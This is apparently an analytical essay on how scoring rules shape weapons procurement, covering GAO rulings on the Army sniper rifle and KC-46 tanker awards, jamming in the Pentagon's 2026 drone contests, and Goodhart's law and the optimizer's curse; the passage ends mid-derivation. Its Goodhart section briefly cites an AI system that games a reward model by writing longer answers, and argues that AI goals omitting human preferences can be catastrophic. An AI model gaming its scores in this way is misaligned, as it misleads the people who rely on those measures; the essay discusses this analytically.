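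Remington's rifle had six critical failures, according to GAO's *Remington Arms Company, Inc* (2006). The company disputed one of them, a broken bolt catch, the part that holds the bolt open. It argued that the rifle could still fire, that nobody had replaced the part, and that with only five failures the rifle would have been rated at least "satisfactory". GAO sided with the Army, finding that the testers had good reason to stop and look for loose fragments and would have replaced the part if Remington had supplied a spare.

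According to Remington, one failure in 6,000 rounds moved the rifle into a lower reliability band. Because reliability ranked so high, that failure also made the combined technical rating "unsatisfactory", whatever the rifle's other ratings. The edge of a band made a small difference look large here, whereas a broad band hid a difference in stoppages in the pistol competition.

### Lowest price and the best-value trade-off

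Under a pass/fail rule with price, the cheapest design that meets the requirements wins. Suppose design A costs $100 million and design B costs $110 million, and the buyer requires at least 60 points on each of the three original criteria. Both designs pass, so A wins on price. B had won the weighted sum, but its 30-point lead on the third criterion no longer counts. The rule is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but like the pistol's drop test, it ignores how far a design exceeds a requirement.

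In a best-value trade-off, an official could pay the extra $10 million for B but would have to explain what the government gets for the money. The Army did this when it chose a sniper rifle from Knight's Armament at an evaluated price of $16.6 million over Remington's at $10.9 million, a premium of about 52 per cent, because Knight's rifle was more accurate and reliable and users preferred it. GAO found the reasoning sound. A trade-off lets the official act on a serious weakness that has no fixed weight, as long as an announced criterion covers it.

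### The tanker award of 2008

In January 2007, the Air Force invited bids for up to 179 tankers, aircraft that refuel others in flight, to begin replacing its KC-135s. Boeing offered a tanker based on its 767 airliner. Northrop Grumman and its European partner, EADS, offered a larger one based on the Airbus A330.

The rules combined minimum requirements with a trade-off between cost and other factors. According to GAO's *The Boeing Company* (2008), every aircraft had to meet the thresholds for nine "key performance parameters" (KPPs), such as the amount of fuel it could deliver at a given distance. Bidders could earn credit for exceeding a threshold, but only up to the objective if there was one: "No consideration will be provided for exceeding KPP objectives." Many less important features were desirable but optional. Mission capability, proposal risk and past performance each counted for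 more than cost.

The two proposals were almost tied. Both received the same colour rating on each of the five parts of mission capability, where blue meant exceptional and green meant acceptable. The Air Force estimated the lifetime cost at $108.044 billion for Boeing's tankers and $108.010 billion for Northrop's, a difference of 0.03 per cent. The decision therefore depended on details that the ratings did not show. The selection official preferred Northrop's aircraft mainly for refuelling and for carrying cargo and passengers, and cited its ability to deliver more fuel at long distances as a key reason.

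That reason broke the rules. The threshold was a line on a graph, and GAO gives one point on it as 94,000 pounds of fuel at a radius of 1,000 nautical miles. The objective was to exceed the line. Both aircraft did, Northrop's by more. The Air Force argued that an objective without a number had no upper limit, so it could keep giving credit for larger margins. GAO found that any aircraft above the line had met the objective, and that the Air Force had said it would give no credit beyond that point.

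Extra fuel is a real advantage in a tanker, but Boeing said it would probably have offered one based on its larger 777 if it had known the Air Force wanted more. GAO agreed that the limit on credit was a key consideration for companies deciding what size of aircraft to offer. A larger aircraft can carry more fuel, but it may cost more and take up more space at airfields.

GAO also found no sign that officials had applied the announced order of importance. In refuelling, most of Boeing's major advantages were in the key parameters, while most of Northrop's were in less important features. GAO accepted that a less important factor can decide a contest when the bidders differ little on the more important ones, as the third criterion did for design B. It upheld this part of the protest because the Air Force had no record of making that comparison.

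GAO concluded that the Air Force had no reasonable basis for passing Northrop on one of the thresholds. A tanker sometimes has to fly faster than the aircraft behind it or accelerate away quickly to avoid a collision, and the maximum operating speed of Northrop's tanker was too low for some of the fighters it had to refuel. Northrop proposed a way around the limit, and the head of the technical team accepted it partly because the A330 had reached higher speeds in dives during flight tests. At GAO's hearing, he admitted that he did not know the usual margin between an aircraft's dive speed and its maximum operating speed.

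GAO upheld Boeing's protest in June 2008 on these and other grounds, including cost errors that, once corrected, made Boeing's proposal cheaper. GAO did not decide that Boeing had the better tanker. The Pentagon told the Air Force in September to cancel the contract and hold a new competition.

### 372 requirements and a price

The next contest left much less to judgement. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Tanker Answer* (2011) describes the rules. Each aircraft had to meet 372 mandatory requirements. The Air Force would then compare prices, adjusted for costs over 40 years such as fuel and changes to runways and hangars. It would look at a list of optional capabilities, as a tie-breaker, only if the adjusted prices were within 1 per cent of each other.

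Northrop declined to bid. Its chief executive, Wes Bush, said the new rules did not give enough value to the added capability of a larger tanker. EADS entered the A330 on its own. In February 2011, the Air Force announced that both aircraft had met all 372 requirements and that Boeing's price was more than 1 per cent lower, so it did not use the optional capabilities to choose between them.

Ralph Crosby, the chairman of EADS North America, put the bids at $20.6 billion for Boeing and $22.6 billion for EADS. By his account, Boeing gained $800 million from lower fuel and building costs, and EADS gained the same amount from a computer model of how well each fleet would perform. If he was right, the rules gave a larger tanker some credit, and the difference in the bids decided the contest. Crosby accused Boeing of making an "extremely lowball offer", but he called the Air Force "absolutely scrupulous"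 in applying its rules, and EADS did not protest.

The rules gave little or no credit for having a finished product. Crosby said that EADS had a "fully developed and operational system", whereas Boeing's KC-46 had not yet flown. When a reporter asked General Norton Schwartz, then the Air Force's chief of staff, why Boeing's proposal did not count as riskier, he replied that he did not think the Air Force had required an aircraft "that was flying in every respect", and that both airliners were established designs.

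In the 2008 contest, evaluators rated Boeing's development costs a moderate risk and Northrop's a low one, and described Boeing's design and integration work as more complex. GAO found that the evaluators had improperly added costs to Boeing's total because of that risk. Their concern may still have been reasonable, but evaluators have less room to act on it in a contest decided by 372 pass-or-fail requirements and price.

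### What the contract required and what operators saw

On older tankers, an operator looks through a window in the tanker's belly and steers the boom, a rigid telescoping tube, into a receptacle on the aircraft that needs fuel. On the KC-46, the operator sits near the cockpit and steers using a three-dimensional display. One pair of cameras supplies the picture in visible light, and an infrared pair allows refuelling without lights. Boeing and the Air Force call this the remote vision system.

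GAO's *KC-46 Tanker Modernization* (2019) reports that the contract required the tanker's remote vision system to provide sufficient visual clarity in all lighting conditions. In flight tests, the picture washed out or went black when the sun was at certain angles. Operators also could not judge depth well enough to refuel safely in all conditions. The boom sometimes struck the other aircraft outside the receptacle, and in many of these cases the operator did not notice. Such a strike can damage an antenna or, on a stealth fighter such as the F-22, the coating that hides the aircraft from radar.

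GAO's *KC-46 Tanker* (2022) also reports that at night, operators using the infrared cameras could not distinguish the tip of the boom from the receiving aircraft. In Janes (2019), an Air Force general said the system gave operators 20/50 vision, meaning they had to be 20 feet away to make out what a person with normal eyesight could at 50.

The Air Force identified the undetected strikes as a critical deficiency in May 2017 and the lack of visual clarity as another in March 2018. It still began accepting aircraft in January 2019, with restrictions on some refuelling. Programme officials still expected the KC-46 to meet all 21 of its high-level performance goals eventually. The goals covered things like reliability, weight and availability, whereas the deficiencies concerned more detailed contract specifications. Someone tracking only the goals could have missed how serious the refuelling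 problems were.

The restrictions seem to have helped. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, recorded no undetected strikes outside the receptacle during operational refuelling tests in fiscal 2022. But the system still performed poorly in low sun and changing light, and the restrictions made the tanker less useful because crews had to interrupt refuelling when the light fell outside the permitted conditions.

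### A requirement Boeing missed and one nobody wrote

The vision system's problems arose mainly in development after the award, when Boeing failed to deliver the visual clarity the Air Force had rightly asked for. The selection rules may have contributed, because the Air Force chose an aircraft that had not flown and so could not watch operators refuel from it in low sun. A pass on visual clarity could therefore show at most that Boeing had a credible plan to provide it.

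The KC-46's boom was a clearer case of a missing criterion. It was too stiff for light aircraft such as the A-10 and F-16, whose pilots had to use extra power to push against it and stay in position. When the boom disconnected, that power could make the aircraft lunge forward and hit it, which could break an A-10's windshield. Programme officials told GAO that the development contract had not specified how much force it should take to compress the boom. The Air Force accepted Boeing's proposed figure in August 2016, so the government had to pay for the redesign, whereas Boeing had to fix the vision system at its own expense.

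Poor development made the lack of a figure more harmful. The Air Force agreed to Boeing's figure without fully testing the boom. GAO also cites a May 2021 report by the Pentagon's Inspector General, who found that Boeing had presented a boom design significantly different from the one it first proposed. Programme officials did not ensure that the boom's critical technologies were demonstrated in a relevant environment, or verify all its functions during tests with other aircraft. Better testing could have exposed the stiffness before the Air Force accepted Boeing's figure.

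A stiffness requirement probably would not have changed the winner in 2011. It would have been the 373rd item on the list, and Boeing could have promised to meet it, as it had with visual clarity. But the requirement would have given the Air Force a standard to test against and a stronger claim that Boeing should pay.

### The redesign

In April 2020, Boeing and the Air Force agreed on a new vision system, later named RVS 2.0, with different hardware and software. Under the agreement, the government might have to pay for design changes made after a preliminary design review. Inside Defense quotes GAO's view that this "effectively, reversed" the original terms, which made Boeing fully responsible for a system that worked in any light.

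GAO urged the Air Force to assess how mature the new technology was and to test a prototype in operational conditions before closing the review, or soon after. The Air Force disagreed, saying it needed to move quickly. It told GAO that the new design was on track to meet "all but one relevant contract requirement", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Department of Defense closed the review on 11 April 2022 and planned to add a new design specification to the contract. By then Boeing was the only supplier, so the Air Force had no competitor to turn to while it settled a detailed standard.

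The schedule has slipped repeatedly. In 2022, GAO reported that the Air Force and Boeing expected to finish development by mid-2024. Flight tests began only in late 2025, according to FlightGlobal's *USAF pauses contract for 75 KC-46 tankers until Boeing fixes deficiencies*. Boeing announced in June 2026 that it had completed initial testing of the new cameras and controls. *Boeing Completes Initial Testing of Improved Remote Vision System for KC-46A Pegasus* (Satam, 2026) gives 2027 as the planned start of the retrofit, but *KC-46 tanker upgrades to be accelerated by U.S. Air Force, Boeing* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the Air Force's own date is early 2028. The Air Force hopes to finish the retrofit in seven years instead of thirteen, but the last aircraft would still not be done until about 2035.

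The Air Force cleared the KC-46 for combat use worldwide in 2022 and had received 116 of a planned 188 by November 2026 (Trevithick, 2026, *Final KC-46 Tankers Under Original Contract With Boeing Ordered By USAF*). It wants 75 more but will not sign that contract until Boeing finishes the new vision system and resolves other issues. The stiff boom has still not been fixed. Boeing has lost more than $8 billion on the programme, so the fixed price did protect the government from much of the cost, but it did not ensure that operators could see the boom clearly.

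### Whether the rival was better

Neither contest showed that the Airbus-based tanker had a better vision system. The Air Force said it would evaluate the refuelling operator's station in the 2008 contest, but the published decision leaves out many details, so an outsider can't tell whether evaluators preferred either company's station. The evaluators recorded two weaknesses in Northrop's refuelling proposal and none in Boeing's. Northrop's were in its boom and in the lighting around the receptacle through which the tanker itself takes on fuel.

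Both aircraft passed in 2011, and the Air Force had no reason to rank them on anything but the adjusted price. Crosby, who described the EADS system as fully developed, represented the losing bidder, although EADS had by then sold its tanker to several countries, including Britain and Australia. That experience might have been a good reason to expect fewer surprises, but it didn't show that operators could see better in low sun. There seems to have been no public side-by-side trial of the two systems.

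## When test conditions differ from conditions of use

A measure can suit its criterion and still mislead if the test leaves out a cause of failure in use, such as an enemy, bad weather, darkness or a tired operator. The Army's testers counted the new pistol's stoppages with the gun in a fixed mount and with soldiers firing it, and got very different results. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, a series of contests for small attack drones, is a useful case because it reportedly had no jamming in its first round but did in its second. Jamming means transmitting radio noise that drowns out the signals between a drone and its operator, or the satellite signals the drone uses to navigate.

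### The right count under the wrong conditions

Suppose a buyer wants drones that hit distant targets, and measures this by counting hits. Two designs have these hit rates:

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Without jamming | 95% | 80% |
| With jamming | 20% | 70% |

A test without jamming favours A by 15 percentage points. If a share j of real missions face jamming, the hit rates in use are:

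A: 0.95(1 − j) + 0.20j

B: 0.80(1 − j) + 0.70j

The two drones are equally good when 0.15(1 − j) = 0.50j, so j is 0.15/0.65, or about 23 per cent. If the enemy jams more often than that, B is the better drone. Testers would not learn this from extra flights without jamming, which would only make the 95 and 80 per cent estimates more precise.

The buyer in this example measures the right quality, so it can keep counting hits and add a jammer to the test. If it had judged the drones on top speed, adding a jammer would have helped very little, and the buyer would have needed a different measure.

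American small drones built before 2022 proved vulnerable to electronic warfare in Ukraine, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*.

### Why organisers leave things out

Realistic tests are expensive. A one-way attack drone destroys itself when it hits its target, so testing can use up many of them. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the official invitation to compete, required companies entering the programme's second round to bring at least 20 drones to a qualifying event at their own expense. At the $4,500 the programme pays for a long-range drone, 20 drones are worth $90,000.

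Safety is another reason test conditions differ from conditions of use. A jammer can disrupt radio and satellite navigation beyond the edge of the test range, and a drone that loses its link may come down in an unintended place. Live warheads add to the danger. In the first round, the organisers made strikes with live ammunition optional and had the companies' own pilots fly the drones.

Organisers also want to run the same test for every entrant. A jammer's effect depends on its power, its distance from the drone and the frequencies it covers. If one company flies closer to the jammer than another, or it starts raining between their turns, the scores partly reflect luck. Even if everyone flies past at the same distance, the jammer may cover the frequencies one drone uses and miss another's, so the organisers' choice of jammer partly determines which designs do badly.

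A simple test therefore makes it easier to tell which design did better, but harder to tell how either would do in a war.

### The first round

The Drone Dominance Program has $1.1 billion to spend on more than 200,000 small drones over four main rounds, which it calls Gauntlets. It ranks the entrants and gives larger orders to those with higher scores. About 25 companies took part in the first round, at Fort Benning, Georgia, from mid-February to early March 2026. Their drones were mostly "first-person view" models, which the operator steers by watching video from an onboard camera.

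Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* describes two main missions, one to find stationary targets at 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 kilometres and the other to find a stationary target in an urban area. The operators came from the Army, the Marine Corps and special operations forces, and had only two hours of training on each drone.

The programme combined results from both missions, the operators' opinions and an estimate of each company's production capacity into a score from 0 to 100, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. Separate evaluators recorded each drone's strike accuracy, setup time and time to find the target. DroneXL (2026) reports that the programme published its scoring method on its website. The press accounts list the components of the score but not their weights, so it is unclear from them how many of a company's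 points came from flying. DefenseScoop quotes an earlier notice to industry, which said that scoring would relate "primarily" to the two missions.

Skycutter, a British company working with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall, came first with 99.3 points. Neros, from California, scored 87.5, followed by Napatree with 80.3, ModalAI with 77.7 and Auterion with 77. Six more companies scored between 70 and 72.9. These top 11 all received orders.

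The two hours of training were also a test condition, and may have been harsher than real use. DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* quotes officials' warning that a capable drone could score poorly if it was hard to operate. Testing after so little training suits a buyer who plans to give drones to ordinary infantry at short notice. It could mislead a buyer who plans to train specialists for weeks, because it would underrate drones that perform better once operators have practiced.

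### Jamming and the winner's score

Skycutter's drone, the Shrike 10 Fiber, unrolls up to 20 kilometres of optical fibre behind it. The fibre carries commands and video, so a radio jammer cannot block them. *Gauntlet Phase 1* suggests that fibre-optic drones strongly impressed the evaluators with their immunity to jamming and very clear video. Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) also mentions the protection against jamming when describing the winner.

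However, Defense Daily says the long-range mission took place in a "non-jamming environment", and Inside Unmanned Systems' article on the winners says the first round did not test resistance to counter-drone systems. If so, immunity to jamming could not have earned Skycutter any points directly.

Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* recounts a better explanation from a talk by Travis Metz, who leads the programme. The long-range course ran under Georgia pines, which weakened radio signals, though the organisers had not intended this. Fibre-optic drones were among the best performers because their operators could still control them under the trees. Skycutter ranked first in the long-distance mission, second in the urban one and third in the operators' evaluations, so its lead probably did not come mainly from being pleasant to use.

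The trees may have given the fibre-optic drone some of the advantage it would have had under jamming, but they are a poor substitute for a jammer, because a radio that hops between frequencies can escape some jammers but still has to get its signal through the branches. The Nightmare, which its Danish developers designed to work under Russian jamming, came eighth with 70.3 points. The test included no jamming, so any resistance to jamming it had could not raise its score.

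Accounts of the first round also disagree about night operations. Zoldi describes urban flights by day and night, Defense Daily mentions an optional night strike that did not count towards the ranking, and Inside Unmanned Systems says the round did not test night operations. All three could be roughly right if some drones flew at night but those flights did not affect the ranking.

### The second round

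The second round began in June with a qualifying event at Camp Grayling, Michigan, where 49 companies brought 79 designs. The finalists then competed at Fort Carson, Colorado, from 24 August to 2 September. Companies could enter one or both of two missions: "deep strike" at long range and "close quarters battle" in and around buildings.

ExecutiveGov reports that the deep-strike drones had to hit a target from 15 kilometres away, and that in both missions operators repeated part of each run after dark. In separate lanes, the drones faced electronic warfare, including jamming, and other counter-drone systems.

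The jamming lanes may have been a smaller change than the organisers had planned. Metz had said that a team would attack the drones' signals throughout the missions, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* had described "continuous electronic warfare". If the jamming stayed mostly in its own lanes, the 15-kilometre strikes may still have shown how the drones fly without jamming.

According to S2MARTS, the judges would consider performance in the field, the operators' opinions, and each company's supply chain and production. S2MARTS called performance with degraded radio or satellite signals "paramount", but said the scoring method "will not be shared". The programme can keep its weights secret because it buys through "other transactions", agreements that aren't covered by the Federal Acquisition Regulation, including its rule on announcing the relative importance of factors.

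A company could also ask for time in a "demo lane" to show a capability that the standard tests missed, and the judges could take it into account. This helps much less with hidden hazards, since companies are unlikely to demonstrate hazards in their own designs.

*Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) gives the results as ranks without points. The table shows them beside the first-round results.

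| Company | First round | Deep strike | Close quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skycutter | 1st (99.3) | 4th | Not in top five |
| Neros | 2nd (87.5) | 3rd | 1st |
| ModalAI | 4th (77.7) | Did not compete | 5th |
| Auterion | 5th (77) | Not in top five | Did not compete |
| Griffon Aerospace | 7th (72) | Not in top five | Not in top five |
| Swarm Defense | No order | 5th | Did not compete |
| XTEND Reality | No order | Did not compete | 3rd |
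| Vector | No order | Did not compete | 4th |
| Perennial Autonomy | Not listed | 1st | Did not compete |
| Hyperscale | Not listed | 2nd | Did not compete |
| ORQA US | Not listed | Not in top five | 2nd |

Military Times reports orders of 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial.

### What the new rankings can show

The table doesn't isolate the effect of turning on the jammers, because too much else changed. Hyperscale and ORQA were new to the leaderboard. Perennial was not entirely new, because it and Napatree, which came third in the first round, both have links to the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

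The designs changed as well. Neros entered its Archer in the first round and the Archer AI, which can steer itself to a target the operator has selected, in the second. Companies could no longer use Chinese motors or batteries. Operators were due to get about three days of training instead of two hours, which would help drones that take longer to learn. Companies could also enter a specialised drone for one mission, whereas the first round combined both missions into a single score.

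Competitors also had different amounts of time to prepare. Kyiv Independent's *Export hurdles and visa waits for Ukrainian companies force Pentagon to slow* reports that export controls and shipping delays kept the Ukrainian company Stellarion's drones from reaching Michigan until the day the company had to drive them to the June qualifier. Many American rivals had weeks to adapt their drones. Stellarion still qualified but missed the top five in deep strike.

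Skycutter's fall to fourth shows how little the ranking can settle. After the first round, Inside Unmanned Systems suggested that jamming might strengthen the position of fibre-optic drones. Fourth place doesn't refute that, since rivals may have improved, a long spool of fibre may have become a burden over 15 kilometres, or Skycutter may have flown a different version of its drone. The ranks also don't show whether Skycutter finished half a point or 30 points behind the winner.

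The organisers' strongest claim of progress calls for caution for similar reasons. They said all 11 designs in the long-range contest reached 15 kilometres, while only 24 per cent of drones in the first round had reached 10. But the first figure counts designs and the second seems to count individual drones, so a design whose drones often fell short could still be among the 11. The June qualifier had also set a minimum range of 10 kilometres, which removed weak designs before the contest started. The drones probably improved, but by less than the two figures suggest.

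Evidence about the jamming comes mostly from companies that sell the jammers or the drones. The Ukrainian company Phantom Defense was one of three that supplied counter-drone equipment at Fort Carson. LB.ua's *РЕБ української Phantom Defense випробували у США в межах програми Drone Dominance* (2026) reports that the company claims its jammers suppressed drones in the contest. 24 Канал's *Українська РЕБ глушила дрони на військовій базі США* notes that the company did not publish how many drones it stopped, which models they were or how often it failed. Perennial says its drones proved reliable in "heavily contested conditions". Both claims could be true, but neither shows which of the other drones would survive jamming.

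Testers could isolate the effect of jamming by flying the same design at the same targets with the jammer on and off, in random order and with similar operators. Any difference in hit rates would be due mainly to the jammer. The programme planned a similar comparison at the June qualifier, where, according to S2MARTS, the companies' own pilots would fly fibre-optic drones with and without the fibre. That would show how much a drone depended on its fibre, which the overall ranking can't show.

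### Late deliveries

The first-round winners had to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest roughly two and a half months later. By 25 August 2026, more than five months after the contest, the military had received 13,440 of the 22,320 drones it ordered, about 60 per cent. Only three of the 11 companies had finished delivering, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026).

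Those three were Neros, Ukrainian Defense Drones and Griffon, which had come second, sixth and seventh. Skycutter had not finished, and the programme's website listed the drones Skycutter had delivered as "pending inspection". Roblin says this could mean a component problem or a bureaucratic delay outside the company's control. Ukrainian Defense Drones' deliveries were also pending inspection, so even a finished order might not yet be usable.

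Flying scores were unlikely to predict deliveries, but the programme had also assessed production capacity, and Ascent AeroSystems, which it rated the most production-ready, was not among the three that finished. The delays were probably caused by a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that US law allows the military to buy. A company needs very few of these parts for a two-week contest in which each team uses up ten drones, but it needs thousands to fill an order and has to compete for them with the other winners.

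The programme expected some trouble because its orders were meant to push suppliers into making more parts. For the second round, it also required each company that passed the June qualifier to supply 120 drones on time or leave the contest. That is a better test than a factory visit, but 120 drones is only 1.5 per cent of the 8,000-drone order that the first-placed company in each mission could expect. A company might build 120 drones from parts it already has and run short later. S2MARTS therefore also provides for a 20 per cent cut in payment for late drones and allows the government to cancel any still missing after eight months.

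### A snapshot and its consequences

The organisers called the first leaderboard "a snapshot of how the invited vendors performed" in missions that military personnel had designed, and did not claim to have found the best drones in America. They said they were choosing existing technology for present needs. They had planned harder rounds from the start, and by March 2026 programme documents described a second round with counter-drone systems and at least one night mission.

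This is a reasonable defence of the leaderboard, since a first contest with jamming, darkness and moving targets might have defeated nearly every entrant and shown little about the differences between them. It is a weaker defence of buying so many drones based on the leaderboard, because troops may have to use them against an enemy who jams. However, some of the designs had been used in harsher conditions than those at Fort Benning. Ukrainian forces already used the Shrike in large numbers, and Neros had been sending Archers to Ukraine since 2023. A buyer could reasonably give that experience a lot of weight, even though it was not part of the announced flying tests.

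Gauntlet 2.5, a contest for reusable bomber drones, was delayed from October to November, partly because Ukrainian companies had trouble with export permits and visas. It took place at Camp Grayling on 13 November with eight suppliers, six of them Ukrainian, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. Applications for the third main round closed on 13 October, and NSTXL's *Drone Dominance* says its request to companies describes more complex scenarios.

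A harder test can still go out of date. At a Senate hearing in March, Senator Jeanne Shaheen objected to the six months between rounds, because drone makers she had met in Ukraine were changing their designs every two weeks. Metz replied that Ukrainian companies were taking part and had committed to manufacturing in the United States, which did not address the interval. The plans for the third round come closer to addressing it, because S2MARTS describes a test site that would be available for longer periods, with satellite-navigation jamming and other defences that companies cannot easily reproduce themselves, so that they could adapt their drones within weeks.

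## Does choosing the highest score favour hidden weakness?

A buyer who ignores some quality of a design might expect to get an average amount of it. There is an argument that the buyer will usually get less, because a contest favours designs that gave up the ignored quality to score well elsewhere. It has four premises:

1. The score omits a quality that matters.
2. Designers know how the score works.
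3. Improving the score costs some of the omitted quality.
4. The buyer takes the design with the highest score.

If all four are true, the winner will tend to be weak where nobody looked.

### Testing the premises

A weapon has thousands of properties and a buyer scores only a few, so the buyer nearly always leaves out something important. But an omission affects the choice only if the designs differ in the omitted quality. If every truck in a contest has an equally safe fuel line, ignoring fuel lines doesn't change which truck is best.

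Designers usually know at least roughly how their designs will be scored. Keeping the scoring secret, as the drone programme did in its second round, wouldn't remove the problem. If fast trucks tend to have weak frames, a buyer who picks the fastest truck will probably get a weak frame even if no company knew that speed counted. Announcing the scoring makes this worse by giving companies a reason to thin the frame on purpose.

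The most doubtful claim is that a design scores better by giving up some of the quality that the criteria omit. This fits some cases. The lighter parts that stopped the Army's pistol from firing when dropped may also have made two triggers splinter. The claim fits the KC-46 tanker's stiff boom less well, because the stiffness did not obviously help Boeing meet the Air Force's requirements or lower its price. The stiffness looks more like an oversight than a trade-off, and a more careful company might have avoided it without losing any points.

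The rules determine whether the buyer must choose the highest-scoring design. A weighted sum requires it, but a best-value trade-off lets the buyer choose a lower-scoring one, and a buyer can also choose several winners.

### Luck in the test

A winner can disappoint its buyer even if no designer responded to the score. Test results depend partly on luck, and the highest of several results is likely to reflect good luck. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, which the online explainer *Optimizer’s curse* reproduces, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a buyer who relies on it overestimates the option's value by an average of 0.85.

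Real designs differ in quality, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. Suppose there are ten designs and luck accounts for half the variance in their scores. On average, the winner will score about 2.2 standard deviations of true quality above the mean, but its true quality will be only about 1.1 above it. The buyer has still chosen well, but the design is probably not as good as its score suggests.

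Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Here, that means moving each score towards the value expected before the test, and moving it further when the test is noisier. If all the designs had the same amount of testing and the same prior expectation, the adjustment lowers the winner's score but leaves the order unchanged. It can change the order if one design earned its lead in a much shorter test than the others. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler replaced some faulty simulation results but still found that disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart.

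The optimizer's curse concerns the quality the buyer measured. It is a reason to expect the winning rifle to be less reliable than its test result indicated, but not to expect it to be unsafe.

### Effort moved to what counts

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models how a worker responds when the employer can measure only some of the worker's tasks. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test results. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

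Suppose the employer can measure work on basic skills exactly and cannot measure work on higher-level thinking at all. In the model, the best rate of pay for basic skills is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more on higher-level thinking. C₁₂ describes how effort on one task changes the burden of doing more of the other. C₂₂ describes how quickly extra work on higher-level thinking becomes burdensome.

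If both kinds of effort are worth 1 and the tasks compete for the teacher's time, so that C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best rate is 0.5. If the tasks help each other and the ratio is −0.5, the best rate rises to 1.5, so the employer should reward the measured task more strongly when it supports the unmeasured one. When the tasks compete and the unmeasured one is valuable enough, the formula gives a negative rate, so the employer should penalise measured success.

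Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a builder whose care can't be measured but is essential to the value of the job. If care and speed compete for the same hours, any bonus for finishing on time leads the builder to spend no time on care. The best contract therefore pays a fixed amount. This conclusion holds only if builders will do some careful work without a bonus.

A weapons competition can't easily copy that contract, because the award is a very large bonus for a high score. But the buyer can weaken the incentive after the award. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite Laffont and Tirole's finding that concern about quality helps explain cost-plus contracts, in which the government covers a supplier's costs instead of fixing the price. A fixed price gives the supplier a strong reason to save money, including on things the contract doesn't specify.

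### Exploiting the scoring rule

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test. A teacher who drills basic skills at least teaches them, but this teacher raised the scores without teaching anything. Goodhart's law, which covers cases like this, holds in its popular form that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse when somebody tries to use them for control.

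David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four kinds, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise. One kind, "regressional" Goodhart, occurs whenever the score matches the goal imperfectly, as when a basketball coach picks players by height alone. The tallest players will usually be better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. The optimizer's curse is a case of this in which random error causes the mismatch.

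In "extremal" Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the normal range fails at the extremes. A lighter rifle may be easier to handle until it becomes so light that recoil spoils the next shot. In "causal" Goodhart, the score and the goal are correlated, but raising the score does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of an AI system that learns to write longer answers. Informative answers tend to be long, but adding words doesn't add information. In "adversarial" Goodhart, somebody deliberately games the measure, as the teacher in Greenville did. Developers who tune AI models to a leaderboard can fall into any of these categories.

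The damage depends partly on how large the mismatch can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy:

M = G + ξ

If the discrepancy ξ follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), they find only a weak form of Goodhart's law. The law becomes strong if very large discrepancies are common enough compared with very large values of the goal. Most extreme scores then come from an extreme discrepancy, so among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal. A contest is closer to this second case when one entrant may find a loophole that raises its score more than any honest improvement could.

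While a design has weight, money and time to spare, its designers can improve both scored and unscored qualities. Once they have used all three, they can raise the score further only by giving up some other quality. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) cites a formal argument by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that leaving some human preferences out of an AI system's goals can be catastrophic when the system makes optimal use of its resources. Few weapons are that close to optimal, so in ordinary contests some gains in score probably require sacrifices and others don't.

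### When selection helps and when it harms

A simple formula shows how that mixture affects the winner. Let M be a design's score and U its unmeasured quality, both in standard deviations from the average of the entrants. Suppose they are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve and a straight line describes the average relationship between them. If their correlation is ρ, then

U = ρM + a part unrelated to M

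Choosing the highest score selects a high M but has no effect on the unrelated part, which is still zero on average. The winner's expected unmeasured quality is therefore

ρ × (expected highest of n scores)

The table gives the results for several numbers of entrants.

| Entrants | Expected highest score | Winner's unmeasured quality if ρ = −0.5 | If ρ = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.28 | +0.28 |
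| 3 | 0.85 | −0.42 | +0.42 |
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.77 | +0.77 |
| 25 | 1.97 | −0.98 | +0.98 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −1.25 | +1.25 |

Choosing the design with the highest score makes hidden weakness more likely if scores correlate negatively with the unmeasured quality, and less likely if they correlate positively. If there is no correlation, the winner should be average in that quality. Either effect grows with the number of entrants.

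These are averages. With ten entrants and a correlation of −0.5, the winner would still be better than average in the unmeasured quality about one time in five. The effect is larger for serious hazards. If the worst 5 per cent of designs are dangerous, a buyer who picked the top scorer of ten would get a dangerous one about 17 per cent of the time at a correlation of −0.5, compared with 5 per cent for a random choice. At +0.5, the buyer would get one well under 1 per cent of the time.

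The sign of the correlation depends on why the entrants differ. Suppose each company has a level of skill, k, which raises both qualities, and moves an amount of effort, d, from the unmeasured quality to the measured one:

M = k + d

U = k − d

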